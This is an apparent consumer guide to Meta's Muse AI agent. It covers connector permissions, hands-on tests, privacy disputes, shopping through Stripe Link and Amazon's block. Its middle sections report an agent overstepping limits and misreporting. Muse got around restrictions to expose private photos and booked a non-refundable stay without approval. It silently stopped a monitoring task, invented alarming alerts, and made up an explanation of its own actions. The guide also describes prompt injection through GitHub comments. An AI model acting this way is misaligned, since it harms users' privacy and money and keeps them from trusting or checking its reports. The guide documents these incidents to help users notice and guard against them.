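Meta promises that Muse won't publish, send or spend anything without the user's approval. The promise covers the actions in the table that are hardest to reverse, such as a Klaviyo mailing to 3,000 customers. It doesn't clearly cover changes inside a service, such as moving a deadline in Asana, overwriting a Dropbox file or editing an entry in QuickBooks. In Cross's description of the QuickBooks connector, Muse checks expenses against stored invoices and marks them as reconciled, meaning that the books and the documents agree. An owner who finds a year of expenses marked that way may not look at them again.

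So anyone granting write access should first try a small edit on something unimportant and see whether an approval request appears.

Read access also carries risks. For example, Muse could use a Granola transcript to draft an email to a client and include a colleague's comment about the client's budget. Deleting the comment helps only before the email is sent.

### Switching on a connector and choosing its access

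According to Cross, connectors have their own section in the app, and each connection uses OAuth. With OAuth, the usual sequence is this:

1. Open the connectors section in Muse and choose the service.
2. Log in on the service's own page, after checking that the web address is right.
3. Read the list of permissions on that page, and pick a folder, project or account if the service offers the choice.
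4. Confirm, and return to Muse.
5. Choose read access in Muse's own settings if the connector allows it, and try a request whose answer is easy to check.

People tend to skip the third step, narrowing the connector's access. How narrow it can be depends on the service and on the permissions the connector requests. GitHub can restrict an outside program to selected repositories, which each hold a project's code, and Dropbox can restrict one to a single folder. QuickBooks is less flexible because Intuit, its maker, has long offered outside programs a single accounting permission that covers both reading and changing the books. If Muse's connector relies on that permission, only Muse's own setting prevents it from changing the books, and Intuit would accept a change if Muse sent one.

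Many business services let the owner create an extra user with limited rights. If that user can connect outside programs, connecting Muse through that account is safer because the service enforces the limits. A cruder method, which works with any service, is to export the few figures Muse needs and paste them into the conversation instead of using a connector.

Users can similarly give the agent specific emails without connecting the whole inbox, as Bell (2026) describes in *How to set up a dedicated email address for your Muse*. This suits someone who wants help with ten supplier emails a month but has fifteen years of private correspondence in the same account. For people who do connect the whole inbox, Dominguez (2026) reports in *Muse Just Beat ChatGPT's Launch 3-to-1* that the email connector removes one-time codes, login links and password-reset links before the agent sees a message.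 This greatly reduces the danger of emailed login codes, although a filter can miss a code in an unusual format.

### Removing a connector

Disconnecting a service in Muse stops new access but doesn't reverse anything Muse did there. An ad campaign that the owner approved last week will keep running and spending, a mailing scheduled in Klaviyo will still go out, and a shared Dropbox link will still open. The safest order is therefore to start with the work already under way:

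1. Cancel any scheduled Muse tasks that use the service.
2. Look in the service for campaigns, mailings and shared links that Muse set up, and stop the unwanted ones.
3. Disconnect the service in Muse.
4. Remove Muse from the list of authorised programs in the service's own settings.
5. Delete what Muse has saved from the service in its memory and files.

### A connector compared with the browser

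Muse can also use most of these services through its browser. Dominguez describes three ways for the agent to reach a service. It uses a ready-made connector if there is one. If not, it can build a connection from the service's public API, the interface that lets programs exchange data with the service, using credentials the user supplies. If there is no API, it opens the website.

If Muse needs the unpaid invoices from QuickBooks, it can request them through a connector and receive a list with the customer, amount and due date labelled separately. If it uses the browser instead, it has to log in, find the right page, set the filter and read the table. It may miss a second page of results or mistake the invoice date for the due date. Reading each page also uses tokens, and a site redesign can break the process.

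The bigger difference is what Muse could do by mistake. A connector can use only the functions its permissions cover, but a browser session has no such limit. An owner who lets Muse log in to QuickBooks to look up one invoice also gives it the ability to delete invoices, add users and perhaps run payroll. Sentinel still checks what Muse sends out, but QuickBooks can't distinguish the agent from the owner.

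Some websites block agents entirely. Connectors avoid this problem because the service has agreed to the connection. The browser needs no login for public pages and gives Muse access to functions that a connector leaves out, but a connector is normally the better choice for anything behind a password.

A connection that Muse builds from a public API deserves more caution than either of the other two, because the user typically supplies an API key and some services issue only keys with full rights. The user should first check whether the service offers restricted keys, ideally with an expiry date.

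### Connectors from outside developers

At first Meta chose which services Muse could connect to. On 18 September, ten days after the launch, Zuckerberg announced that developers could build connectors themselves. "You bring the API," he wrote, and Muse would supply the agent, the browser and the knowledge of what the user wants. A dentist's booking system or a flour wholesaler's ordering site could in principle get a connector this way if it has an API.

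Dominguez described the procedure four days later. The developer submits the connector at muse.ai/platform, and Meta reviews it in three steps. Payments go through Link, Stripe's payment service. Stripe says Link lets American users pay with a saved card at more than a million businesses. Meta had not published a fee, a revenue share or a software development kit, the tools and sample code that usually come with such a programme.

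The missing terms are mainly a problem for developers, who may build a connector for free now and find later that Meta charges for it. For users, Meta's acceptance of a connector is weak evidence that its developer handles data well, because Dominguez doesn't describe what the three steps test. Meta can check how a connector behaves during the review, but it has much less control over the developer's own servers, which receive users' requests.

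This hardly matters for a well-known service like Dropbox, which already holds the user's files. It matters more for a connector from an unfamiliar company. Before switching one on, users should check who runs it and whether it belongs to the service it is named after.

### An illustrative example: a small bakery

This example is invented, but Meta advertises Muse for similar tasks. A bakery owner who sells bread to cafés and cakes over the counter types on the iPad: "Find out who owes us money and write them a reminder. Then make a flyer for the Christmas cakes and suggest a $200 ad campaign." Muse finds one unpaid invoice, for $1,200, which a café should have paid in October.

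| Step | Least access it needs | Where approval falls |
|---|---|---|
| Find the $1,200 invoice | Read access to QuickBooks, or a pasted list of unpaid invoices | None, because the owner granted read access in advance |
| Draft the reminder | Nothing more, if the draft stays in the chat | Before Muse sends the email |
| Design the flyer | Write access to Canva | Before Muse publishes or sends the flyer |
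| Propose the campaign | None for a plan in the chat; read access to the ad account if Muse should use past results | Before Muse spends money |

The first step can go wrong even though Muse only reads data. If the café paid by bank transfer and nobody has entered the payment, QuickBooks still shows the invoice as open. Muse will then write an accurate-looking reminder to a customer who owes nothing. The owner needs to check the bank account before approving the email, and the approval request is unlikely to include a prompt to do so.

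Muse doesn't need access to the owner's email to remind one late customer, because the owner can copy the text from the chat and send it in a minute. Giving Muse permission to send email becomes worthwhile when there are twenty late customers.

Canva is the only one of these services in which Muse really has to create something. Canva's chief product officer, Cameron Adams, told Pogorelec's readers to expect editable designs that match the brand. Errors are likely to be in the text. A wrong price or pick-up date is embarrassing, and a made-up "nut-free" claim on a cake flyer is dangerous, so the owner should read every line before printing.

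Muse can write a complete ad proposal in the chat, with the text, audience, dates and budget, and the owner can enter it in Ads Manager, Meta's program for running ads. Cross reports that if the owner grants Muse write access instead, new campaigns arrive in Ads Manager switched off and the owner has to activate them. That would give the bakery two chances to catch an error, one in Muse and one in Ads Manager.

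The owner should check whether Muse has set the budget per day or for the whole campaign, since Meta allows either. If Muse enters $200 as a daily budget, a week of Christmas advertising costs about $1,400, more than the café owes. The owner should also make sure that the campaign has an end date. An overall spending limit on the ad account adds protection because it applies even if the owner approves the wrong budget.

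### How much to connect

The bakery got all four tasks done with read access to two services and write access to one. Connecting everything at once would have had real advantages. For each connector the bakery withholds, the owner has to copy information by hand, such as the invoice details into an email or the campaign plan into Ads Manager, and can make mistakes. Some questions also need data from several services. To work out which ad sold the most cakes, for example, Muse has to compare the ad account with the shop's sales.

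Evidence for the time saved is thin. Cross cites a figure of up to 20% less time spent on administrative tasks, such as reconciling expenses and writing drafts, among early users. The figure comes from Meta's internal data, and "up to" means that most users saved less. *Meta launches Muse AI for SMBs* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports Alexandr Wang's statement that plumbers, grocers and farmers already used Muse in their businesses, but that shows only that people were trying it.

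Meta told Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta outlines Muse AI use cases for businesses*, that business owners most often ask which ads are working and which are not. Muse needs only read access to the ad account to answer this. Owners should treat the answer with some scepticism, because Meta sells the ads that Muse is assessing. An owner who asks how to improve a weak campaign should also ask whether to stop advertising, and should judge the results by the shop's own sales figures.

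Accounting, code and advertising accounts are the three kinds to leave unconnected at first. A wrong category in QuickBooks looks like any other entry until the accountant finds it months later, and by then the owner may have made decisions based on it. The books also contain customers' details and perhaps employees' pay. Read access is enough for most of what Muse is good for in accounting, including looking for unusual expenses, and an exported report is often enough too.

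Connecting GitHub is risky because a small change to code can have large effects. Many companies have set up GitHub so that an accepted change goes live on their website within minutes. GitHub is also a likely place for prompt injection, since anyone can comment on a public project and Muse may read the comment while working. If Muse can also read a private project, it might then copy private material into a public reply. Developers can limit the connector to one repository and have a person review Muse's proposed changes before accepting them. People who don't write software have no reason to connect GitHub.

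An advertising account can run up charges quickly, and Meta can suspend the account over a misleading ad. Klaviyo requires similar care, although a bad mailing does more harm to a business's reputation than to its finances. Klaviyo also stores the addresses of customers who never agreed to let an AI agent read them.

The other services are better places to start. Canva, Figma, Asana and Notion mostly keep older versions, and people who use them every day will notice an odd change, so write access is reasonable after a few successful test tasks. For Dropbox, giving Muse access to one folder is better than giving it the whole account. Granola and Zoom are more sensitive than they seem, because meeting records can include things other people said in confidence.

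Whatever the service, users should add connectors one at a time, each for a specific task. People have reported failures in Muse's permissions, and the cause of a strange email is much easier to find with two connectors than with twelve.

### When the data belongs to an employer

The bakery's owner can decide alone what to share with Meta, but an employee usually can't, even with a valid login for the company's QuickBooks or GitHub account. Permission to read the data for work doesn't include permission to pass it on to another company.

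The employee should first ask someone responsible for the data whether the company permits outside AI agents, and get the answer in writing. Companies that use Google's or Microsoft's office software can block unapproved programs from connecting. If a connection fails for that reason, letting Muse log in through its browser or forwarding work email to Muse's dedicated address would evade the company's rule and could get the employee fired.

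Connecting work software to Muse may also conflict with the company's commitments to others. Contracts with clients often restrict who may see their documents. In the European Union, an employer normally needs an agreement with any firm that processes personal data on its behalf, and an employee's personal Muse account is unlikely to come with one. Colleagues whose words appear in Granola or Zoom transcripts may have agreed only to notes for the team.

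Connecting Muse to a company's network can expose more than connecting it to any single service. Muse comes with Tailscale, software that joins separate computers into a private network, and Tailscale has published instructions for controlling what the agent can reach on that network. Setting those limits is the network administrator's job. An employee who connects Muse without them might give it access to file servers and internal tools that the task doesn't require.

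The employer may not notice any of this. Columbus found no central view of Muse's access, so security staff depend on the employee telling them or on the lists of authorised programs in each service. When someone leaves, the company can close their work accounts, but facts and files that Muse has already saved stay on a virtual machine tied to the former employee's personal account. Before the first connection, the employer and employee should agree on who will delete this data and how the company can check.

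## How reliably Muse works and keeps to its permissions

Only Meta can count how often Muse makes mistakes. Outsiders have to rely on a handful of hands-on tests, a public dispute about private messages on a Mac, and posts by Meta's own employees. Paul (2026), in *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface*, reviewed more than two dozen of these posts for Reuters. People seldom post about errands that went smoothly, so these reports are better evidence of what can go wrong than of how often it does.

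### Hands-on tests

PYMNTS, a news site about payments, came closest to measuring Muse's success rate in *Meta’s Muse Can’t Order a Pizza Without Help*. It asked Muse to make three purchases, and Muse completed none. One was a repeat order of toilet paper from Amazon. Before Muse could start, the testers had to share their Amazon login through a secure link and connect Gmail and Calendar separately. They blamed this setup more than the AI's reasoning for the trouble. Placing the same order directly on Amazon took them less than 30 seconds.

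The comparison is a little unfair, because anyone who can reorder in 30 seconds once spent time opening an account and saving a card, and Muse's preparations are also mostly a one-time job. But slow preparations alone don't explain why no purchase went through. Three attempts are too few to estimate a success rate, since an agent that completes half of all purchases would still fail three times in a row about one time in eight. A repeat of the Amazon test may also fail for reasons unrelated to Muse's ability, because Amazon, which has security complaints of its own, blocked the agent in September.

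Other testers were happier. Radochia (2026), in *I tried Meta Muse for a week*, used the agent on an Android phone, found it "actually pretty good" and recommended it as the first stop for people new to AI. Bell (2026), in *How to get started with Meta's new AI agent, Muse*, tested it for a few days for Engadget and reported that there was very little to learn before starting. However, an agent that is easy to start using can still make mistakes, such as booking the wrong flight.

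Two further reviews covered a wider range of tasks. ClawBeat's *Muse review* (2026), a summary of a test in Lenny's Newsletter, lists calendar management, personal goals, a morning newsletter for the family and shopping in the browser. Its praise is general, with little detail on how each task turned out. AInauten's *Meta’s Muse AI works and creeps me out* summarises a test by The Verge, in which shopping, email and trip planning mostly worked. The drawback was how much personal information Muse had gathered.

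The Verge's result and PYMNTS's three failures don't necessarily conflict, because a tester can count a good shortlist of products as successful shopping, while PYMNTS counted only completed payments. Muse may be better at finding and drafting than at completing a checkout, but the tests are too few to establish that.

"Mostly worked" is also less reassuring for an agent than for a chatbot. If nine out of ten emails are right, the user still has to read all ten, because nothing marks the bad one. Muse saves time only if checking its work takes much less time than doing the task. A draft of a routine reply is quick to check, but checking a hotel booking may not be much faster than making it, because the user has to compare the dates, cancellation policy and total price.

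Bell, Radochia and Lenny's Newsletter all published before 7 October, so none could have used the iPad app. Their findings about the agent should still apply, since the agent is the same on every device. The tablet version itself remains untested, including whether long approval requests are easy to read and whether notifications arrive on time.

According to Paul, Meta has disclosed that about a quarter of people who set up a Muse account return to it each day. That is a high proportion for such a new product, and it suggests that many people find Muse useful. The figure doesn't measure accuracy, though, and some of them may be returning to correct something.

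### Problems inside Meta before the launch

Meta's employees tried Muse before the public could, and in the week of the launch they were still posting mixed results. Paul reported on several of these posts for Reuters on 8 September. One employee had found Muse so useful on a three-week honeymoon in Indonesia that it became "the third participant". Others had less luck:

- An employee asked Muse to identify the toys in pictures from a child's birthday party. The agent got around its restrictions and exposed the person's private iCloud photos.
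- Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, kept having to log in again, sometimes several times within a few minutes.
- An employee asked Muse to watch for tickets and other items that sell out quickly. It stopped refreshing the page after about 15 minutes, ignored errors without reporting them and sometimes switched the monitoring off for no apparent reason.

Meta did not respond to Reuters about these incidents. Vishal Shah, its vice president of AI products, said more generally that Meta had delayed the release in April to make Muse more secure, and that the extra work had brought it to "the minimum bar" for putting it into people's hands. He also said it was impossible to promise that there would never be a mistake.

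The photo incident is the most serious of the three, and it involved no attacker. The employee made a harmless request, and the agent overstepped in carrying it out. Protection against prompt injection doesn't help much with this kind of failure, because the agent is acting on its own user's request. Narrow permissions do help, since Muse has fewer other photos to expose if it can access only the album with the party pictures.

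The failed monitoring is likely to affect more people. On the iPad, a ticket search that stopped after 15 minutes looks the same as one that hasn't found anything yet. Users can ask Muse to report at fixed times even when there is no news, so that they will notice the failure when a report doesn't arrive. For important tickets, it is safer to also set an alarm and check in person.

Axios reported on 2 September that a Meta model had breached another company during testing, after a contractor gave the model internet access. Alexandr Wang told Axios that Meta, unlike other leading labs, had not needed to pause any work over safety, but had "meaningfully increased" its spending on safety. The breach happened in a test and not in a customer's account, so it is only indirect evidence about Muse.

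### The dispute over Messages on the Mac

In late September, Jason Aten, a columnist for Inc. magazine, accused Muse of reading private conversations in the Messages app on his Mac and uploading them without his permission. AppleInsider's *Meta Muse AI reportedly read Mac Messages without consent* (2026) repeated the accusation in stronger terms, and its summary described Muse as "stealing" messages even from people who had told it not to. When the iPad version came out nine days later, AppleInsider told its readers not to download it.

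Meta denied the accusation. Andy Stone, its vice president of communications, said that Muse can read Messages only if the user has turned on both the Messages connector in Muse and the Mac's Full Disk Access permission. That permission lets an app read nearly all the files on the computer, including mail and messages that macOS otherwise protects.

Tests by independent developers support part of this answer. Reece (2026), in *Muse privacy and trust*, added test code to his own Mac app to see whether it could read the Messages database without Full Disk Access, and macOS blocked it. He then tried to go through another app that already had the permission, but the Mac displayed a warning that Aten would have noticed. Heer (2026), in *Apple Says It Will Further Lock Down MacOS*, cites another developer, Jeff Johnson, who tried to reproduce the events and concluded that Aten must have granted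 Full Disk Access at some point. Aten's follow-up column suggests that he may have turned it on and then off again, though Heer found the account confusing.

Aten says he explicitly declined the connector and later found it switched on in Muse's settings. The developers' tests can't settle this, because macOS enforces only its own permission. Once an app has Full Disk Access, users rely on its maker to keep it from reading their messages when the connector is off. Aten may well have granted the Mac permission, as Meta says, and Muse may still have disregarded his choice to decline the connector.

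Muse's first explanation of the incident, that it had read Aten's notifications, added to the confusion. Reece believes the agent made this explanation up. A language model can produce a plausible reason for an action without any record of the real one.

AppleInsider's charge of theft therefore goes further than the evidence. It is also a weak argument against the iPad app, because iPadOS has no Full Disk Access and normally prevents apps from reading each other's data. The Mac app matters to iPad owners mainly if they install Muse on both devices, because both apps connect to the same agent. A message that Muse reads on the Mac could then turn up in a conversation on the iPad.

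Apple responded on 2 October with a notice to developers, which Gruber (2026) reproduces in *Apple Is Going to Further Tighten the Screws on Full Disk Access*. Apple said it had created the permission for backup apps, and that some developers were using it in ways that exposed people's files, mail, messages and browsing history "without users’ full knowledge and understanding". It announced extra controls that would give an app such access only after "very explicit user action". The notice doesn't mention Meta, but Heer thought it was very clearly a response to Aten's column.

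Both writers had reservations, though. Gruber worried that experienced users might lose a permission they rely on. Heer pointed out that tighter rules could put other companies' agents at a disadvantage to Apple's Siri, which has privileged access to the system, although he doubted that this was Apple's motive. The change is welcome for most Muse users, because few errands require an agent to read every file on a computer. A Mac owner who has given Muse Full Disk Access can withdraw it in the Privacy & Security settings.

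### Signal messages on phones and Macs

The next complaint came from a Meta employee who was using Muse on her own phone. Muse reminded her to answer her sister's message on Signal, a messaging service that encrypts messages so that only the sender and the recipient can read them. She called this "an extreme privacy violation" and wrote that she had never given Muse access to other apps. A colleague then discovered that Muse had permission by default to read notifications on Android phones.

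Reuters worked with staff from Signal and the AI Now Institute, a non-profit that studies the effects of AI on society, to test whether Muse could read Signal messages on different systems. On an Android phone, Muse got the text from notifications. On a Mac, it used screenshots and the accessibility tools that Apple provides for people with disabilities. Neither method involved a connector. On an iPhone, the same requests failed.

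Bot Mutiny's *Reuters Tests Show Muse Accessing Signal Text Through Device Permissions* (2026) notes that the tests don't show a break in Signal's encryption. Encryption protects a message on its way to the phone, but the phone has to display it as readable text, which any program with permission to see the notification or the screen can also read.

Daniel Roberts, a spokesman for Meta, replied that Muse can reach other apps only through permissions that users explicitly grant. That may be true, but it doesn't answer the employee's complaint. A person who taps "allow" during setup so that Muse can see notifications is unlikely to realise that this includes private messages from every app that shows a preview. Meta also presents connectors as the way people choose what Muse can see, yet in this case the agent read from an app that nobody had connected. The main fault is that the permission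 was far broader than the user had reason to expect.

The Mac result is also relevant to Aten's case. Reece and Johnson tested access to the stored message database, but Muse can evidently also read text on a Mac's screen. That could explain how an agent read a few visible messages, though it would hardly explain the upload of a whole message history.

Apple changed macOS again in the week of the Reuters report. According to Bot Mutiny, the update restricts the accessibility route and adds permissions specifically for agents. Mac owners should install it and check which permissions Muse has for accessibility, screen recording and files. Android users can withdraw Muse's access to notifications, or set Signal to hide names and message text in its previews.

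The iPad is probably closer to the iPhone than to the Mac in this respect, since iPadOS and iOS restrict apps in much the same way. However, Reuters reported no iPad test, and a result from one iPhone may not hold for later versions. Using Muse only on an iPad avoids both of the routes that worked, but being careful on the iPad doesn't protect someone who also has Muse on an Android phone.

### False alerts and an unwanted booking

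Some employees feared that Muse was showing them other people's data. One was chatting with it about tides and fishing weather when it added the balances of two bank accounts, $2,722.58 at Capital One and $5,899.57 at Charles Schwab. He had never discussed banking with Muse or connected an account. Others got messages about a childcare request they hadn't made and products they hadn't ordered. Constantin (2026), in *‘An extreme privacy violation’*, adds that Muse offered to write to the seller of a coffee table for one employee, in a conversation that wasn't the employee's.

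Meta says Muse made up much of this. In early November a member of its Superintelligence team told the feedback group that built-in prompts push the agent to contact users between sessions, and that it appeared to make up messages in response. These messages tended to be about "the most uncomfortable topics", such as money and security. Roberts told Reuters that many of the apparent mix-ups were hallucinations (false but plausible output) and that Meta had already addressed them. He called the examples "isolated incidents".

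The explanation is plausible because a language model can easily invent a bank balance that is exact to the cent, and giving each user a separate virtual machine should make a mix-up between accounts less likely. But Reuters could not establish whether the balances were invented or belonged to someone else, and the word "many" means that some cases may have had a different cause. Meta could resolve this by checking its records and publishing the result.

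Even if every such message was false, the problem matters for anyone who relies on Muse's reminders. An invented warning about an overdrawn account could lead someone to move money in a hurry. Approval requests don't prevent this, because Muse doesn't need permission to message its own user. It is safer to check the bank's app before acting on any alert about money.

Another employee reported that Muse had booked a non-refundable Airbnb stay without permission. This is the most damaging report for the approval system, since Meta promises that Muse will ask before it buys anything. The post alone doesn't show what went wrong. Sentinel, the program that should send the approval request, may have failed, or the employee may have given a broader permission earlier or approved the booking without reading it. Meta's only public answer is the general one from Roberts.

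Users may have to pay for such a mistake, since Paul reports that Muse's terms of service hold them responsible for what the agent does. A low spending limit on the card Muse uses is therefore better protection than a complaint afterwards, and it works even when no approval request appears.

Meta concedes that Muse makes mistakes and that it invented messages, but no one in these replies admits that Muse disregards permissions. Stone and Roberts both maintain that access depends on what the user has allowed. Meta says it has dealt with the invented messages. The only specific fix reported so far for the unexpected access to Signal came from Apple.

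### The shared conversations

In October Muse had a privacy failure that came from its chat-sharing feature rather than the agent's judgement. Researchers were able to open 6,800 chats that users had shared with other people, according to Washenko's *Meta suspends Muse chats sharing feature after it left private details exposed* (2026). Some contained internal company documents. Human Resources Director's *Meta Muse AI stops sharing feature as corporate leaks exposed* (2026) mentions data on employees' absences and a job candidate's confidential preparations.

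Meta responded by suspending the feature. The people affected had chosen to share their chats, but presumably with a colleague or friend, not the public. Anyone who shared a Muse chat before 20 October should assume that strangers may have read it, and should change any password or access code it contained. If the chat included an employer's data, they should also tell the employer.

Sharing a conversation with an agent is riskier than sharing one with a chatbot because the agent may have copied private data into it. A business owner who asks Muse why sales fell might get an answer that includes customers' names and unpaid amounts. If Meta brings sharing back, copying the relevant paragraph into an email will still be safer than sharing the whole conversation.

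### Hostile instructions and the bug bounty

Muse Spark can still fall for prompt injection, which is why Meta places its main protection outside the model.

Meta's bug bounty reportedly pays outside researchers up to $300,000 for reporting a security flaw, and $130,000 for a prompt injection that affects a single user. These sums don't show how often an attack would succeed. To judge that, users would need to know how many hostile emails and web pages Meta had tried on Muse, and how many led to an unwanted action.

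A bug bounty also works only if the person who finds a flaw would rather take the reward than use or sell the flaw. The bounty gives ordinary users a reason to expect regular fixes and to install updates promptly.

### Signs that something has gone wrong

Most of these failures leave a trace that a user can notice without technical knowledge. A single odd entry often has a harmless cause, but checking it takes only a few minutes.

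| What the user notices | Possible causes | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| An entry in the audit trail that matches no request | A forgotten scheduled task, Muse acting on its own suggestion, or hidden instructions | Cancel the task, disconnect the service involved and look at that service's own history |
| An email, booking or purchase without an approval request | An old standing permission, or a failure of the approval system | Contact the recipient or seller at once, then review the standing permissions |
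| An alert about an unfamiliar account or order | An invented message, or possibly someone else's data | Check with the bank or shop directly, without using links from the alert |
| A remark about something in an app that isn't connected | A broad permission on a phone or Mac | Review access to notifications, the screen and files on every device with Muse |
| A connector that the user had declined | An accidental tap, or a fault in Muse | Switch it off, and remove the matching permission on the device |
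| A monitoring task that has gone quiet | No news, or a task that has stopped | Compare the last check in the audit trail with the agreed schedule |

A missing approval request is the hardest of these to notice because nothing appears on the screen, and the user finds out only from the result. Anyone who lets Muse send email or spend money should therefore check the sent folder and the card statement about once a week. The user should also ask Muse now and then, particularly after an update, to send them a test email. If Muse sends it without an approval request and the user hasn't given it standing permission to send mail, the user should remove its write access to email until the cause is clear.

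Users should take screenshots of the message, the settings and the audit trail before changing anything. Meta, a bank or an employer may need them later, and Aten's case shows how hard it is to work out afterwards which permissions were on.

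## Shopping with Muse and the websites that block it

*Meta and Amazon discuss ending Muse shopping bot blockade* (Herrera, 2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg has called shopping Muse's top use case, and that by October more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up the app. A purchase can fail even when Muse makes no mistakes, because the shop must also allow the agent to use its site. Amazon has blocked Muse since 20 September.

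### From the search to the payment

In this example, a user types on the iPad, "Find a quiet coffee grinder for under $120 and order it." The grinder and its prices are invented, but the payment process follows Meta and Stripe's description.

Muse starts by reading product pages and reviews in its browser. A word like "quiet" leaves it a lot of freedom, so it helps to include anything the user cares about in the request, such as the colour or the latest acceptable delivery date. It also helps to say whether outside sellers are acceptable, because many large shops list goods from other companies, whose return rules can be worse.

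Muse then puts a grinder in the basket, picks a delivery option and fills in the address. Many shops show the full price only at this point. A grinder listed at $109 might cost $127 with delivery and sales tax, and Muse has to guess whether the $120 limit included those. Users can avoid this problem by saying that the limit includes delivery and tax.

Next, the user approves the total in the chat, a step Stripe promises for every purchase. A total of $127 doesn't show whether Muse chose the right grinder, so before approving, the user should also check the model number, the seller and the return policy.

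Muse pays through Stripe's Link service, which has more than 300 million users worldwide. If the shop accepts Link, Muse uses the card or other payment method the user has saved in Link. If it doesn't, Link creates a virtual card number that works only once, for the approved purchase, and Muse enters it in the shop's ordinary payment form.

The one-time number mainly protects against theft, because criminals who later steal the shop's customer records get a number that no longer works. It should also stop the shop from charging the card again, such as for a subscription the user didn't notice. It doesn't protect against a wrong order, which Link will still pay for.

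Stripe announced this service for consumers in the United States. Meta said at launch that it would later add Shop Pay, a payment service from the e-commerce company Shopify.

### What the purchase protection covers

Purchases that Muse makes through Link can come with free insurance. Link's *What’s covered with protections?* gives the limits in the table, and Link's *When does my protection start and end?* gives the coverage periods.

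| Protection | Most it pays per claim | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Damage, loss and theft | $500 | 90 days |
| No-fee returns | $250 | 90 days |
| Price protection, for when the price drops after the purchase | $500 | 90 days |
| Refund guarantee, only for purchases through Muse | $1,000 | Set in the insurance policy |

The 90 days start at purchase or delivery, whichever comes first. That is nearly always the purchase, so a sofa that takes two months to arrive has only a month of cover left.

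The refund guarantee is the most relevant to an agent's mistakes. Guarantees of this kind usually pay when a shop refuses to take back something the customer doesn't want, such as a grinder in the wrong colour. Link's *What’s not covered for refund guarantee protection?* lists many exclusions, including several things people are likely to ask Muse to buy, such as tickets for flights, concerts and sporting events, perishable goods, used goods and anything personalised. The guarantee also excludes items for professional or commercial use, such as a mixer that a bakery owner has Muse order for the business. Even for an eligible item, it doesn't refund delivery charges or taxes.

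A purchase through Link doesn't automatically qualify for any of the four protections. Under Stripe's legal terms, *Link Purchase Protections* (2026), eligibility depends on the shop and the goods, among other things. According to Link's *What are purchase protections?*, users can check whether a purchase is eligible in a confirmation email or on the Activity page of their Link account. It's best to check soon after the purchase, while the shop's own return period is still running.

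Under the terms, closing a Link account ends the protection immediately, except for claims already under way, so anyone who gives up on Muse should keep the account until the 90 days are over. The terms also limit the protection to residents of the United States, although the help page with the limits describes it as available wherever Muse is. Because the terms are the contract, users in Canada or Europe should assume they have no cover.

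Cover Genius handles the claims, and Stripe owes the user nothing if the insurer refuses to pay. The shop is still the first place to complain, because Stripe's *Consumer Terms of Service* makes it responsible for the quality of the goods, returns and, with few exceptions, refunds.

### The partner shops

Meta's five retail partners for Muse are Best Buy, Gap, Sephora, Walmart and Wayfair. They sell electronics, clothes, cosmetics, groceries and furniture, which covers much of what a household orders online. *Amazon Blocked Meta's Shopping Bot, So Zuckerberg Cut A Deal* (Tiarsmith, 2026) reported that Zuckerberg announced retail partners within days of Amazon's block.

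A partnership means at least that the shop has agreed to let Muse buy there, so it won't deliberately block Muse. But Muse may not get the same price as a regular customer with a membership or a stored coupon. Anyone with such a discount should compare Muse's total with the price in the shop's own app before approving the purchase.

Purchases can also go wrong on sites that allow Muse. Users had problems buying from Walmart, which said these were unintentional. That is believable, since Walmart had good reason to want the orders. Pal (2026) wrote in *Amazon is saying bye-bye to Muse* on 1 November that Walmart was embracing the agent, as was Shopify, whose software runs many smaller online shops.

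### Why a shop may stop an agent it has invited

Online shops get a great deal of automated traffic that they don't want. Scrapers, programs that copy prices and product data in bulk, slow the site down and pass the data to competitors. Other programs try stolen passwords or buy up scarce goods for resale. Large shops therefore use software that estimates how likely each visitor is to be a program. It typically combines several clues:

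- **The user-agent string.** Every browser sends this short text to say what kind of program it is. An honest agent can identify itself here, but any program can send a false one.
- **The network address.** Most customers connect from a home or a mobile network. Muse's browser runs in Meta's cloud, so its requests come from a data centre, as a scraper's often do.
- **The behaviour.** A person scrolls, hesitates and goes back. A program may open twenty product pages in a minute and type an address in an instant.
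- **The account.** A login from an unfamiliar computer in another state, followed at once by a purchase, is also what a thief with a stolen password would produce.

No single clue proves much, but enough of them together can lead the software to show the visitor a puzzle, slow the connection or refuse the order. An agent comparing coffee grinders for its user can match a scraper on nearly all of these clues, and the traffic doesn't show that a customer sent it.

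To make an exception for Muse, a shop that has invited it needs a reliable way to recognise it. The shop can accept visits from a list of Meta's network addresses, or require a digital signature that only Meta's systems can produce. A name in the user-agent string isn't enough, because scrapers would soon copy it. Both methods require technical work by the shop and Meta, and a shop can easily sign an agreement before its security software is ready for Muse. The Personal Agent Protocol, which Meta and its partners proposed in October, is meant to give shops a common way to recognise agents.

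### When Muse can't finish an order

Amazon shows the user a pop-up that reads, "Continued access by an unauthorized AI agent violates Amazon’s Conditions of Use," according to *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026). Other websites are often less clear about the block. Muse may report a puzzle it can't solve, a page that never loads, a rejected login or a payment that fails without explanation.

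The user should first check the order history in the shop's own app, because an order can go through even if the last page showed an error. Trying again would then buy a second grinder.

If there is no order, ordering by hand is usually quickest, because Muse has already done the searching, which is the slow part. The user can ask Muse for the exact model number and the best price it found, open the shop's app or website next to Muse on the iPad, and order in a minute or two. Muse's refund guarantee won't cover the order, because Muse didn't place it.

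The other option is to have Muse search for the same model at a partner shop. Searching by model number is much more reliable than searching by description. The price may be higher, but for a $20 item the difference may matter less than the time saved.

If a site hasn't banned agents, a puzzle or login page is a smaller obstacle, because the user can watch Muse's browser and type in it. Muse may be able to continue once the user solves the puzzle there.

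But when a shop clearly refuses, as Amazon does, asking Muse to keep trying or to find a way around the block could put the user's account at risk, because the user has accepted the shop's conditions. Buying a coffee grinder isn't worth that risk for someone with years of orders, digital purchases and a paid membership in one account.

### Amazon's complaints and Meta's answers

Amazon asked Meta to remove its store from Muse, and Meta declined. According to Constantin, Amazon began blocking the agent on the evening of Sunday 20 September. Amazon complained to Bishop, who first reported the block, that Meta had never told the company Muse would access its store, that the agent doesn't identify itself while browsing, and that it appears to capture and store customers' login details.

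Meta has publicly answered only the third, by promising at launch that Muse can use stored passwords without seeing them. TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) describes the two companies' statements as partly contradictory, but both can be true. Meta's system stores Amazon passwords, as Amazon suspects, and the model that does the shopping doesn't see them, as Meta says. This design reduces the risk of theft but doesn't remove it. Whether Amazon should have to accept another company keeping its customers' passwords at all is still unresolved.

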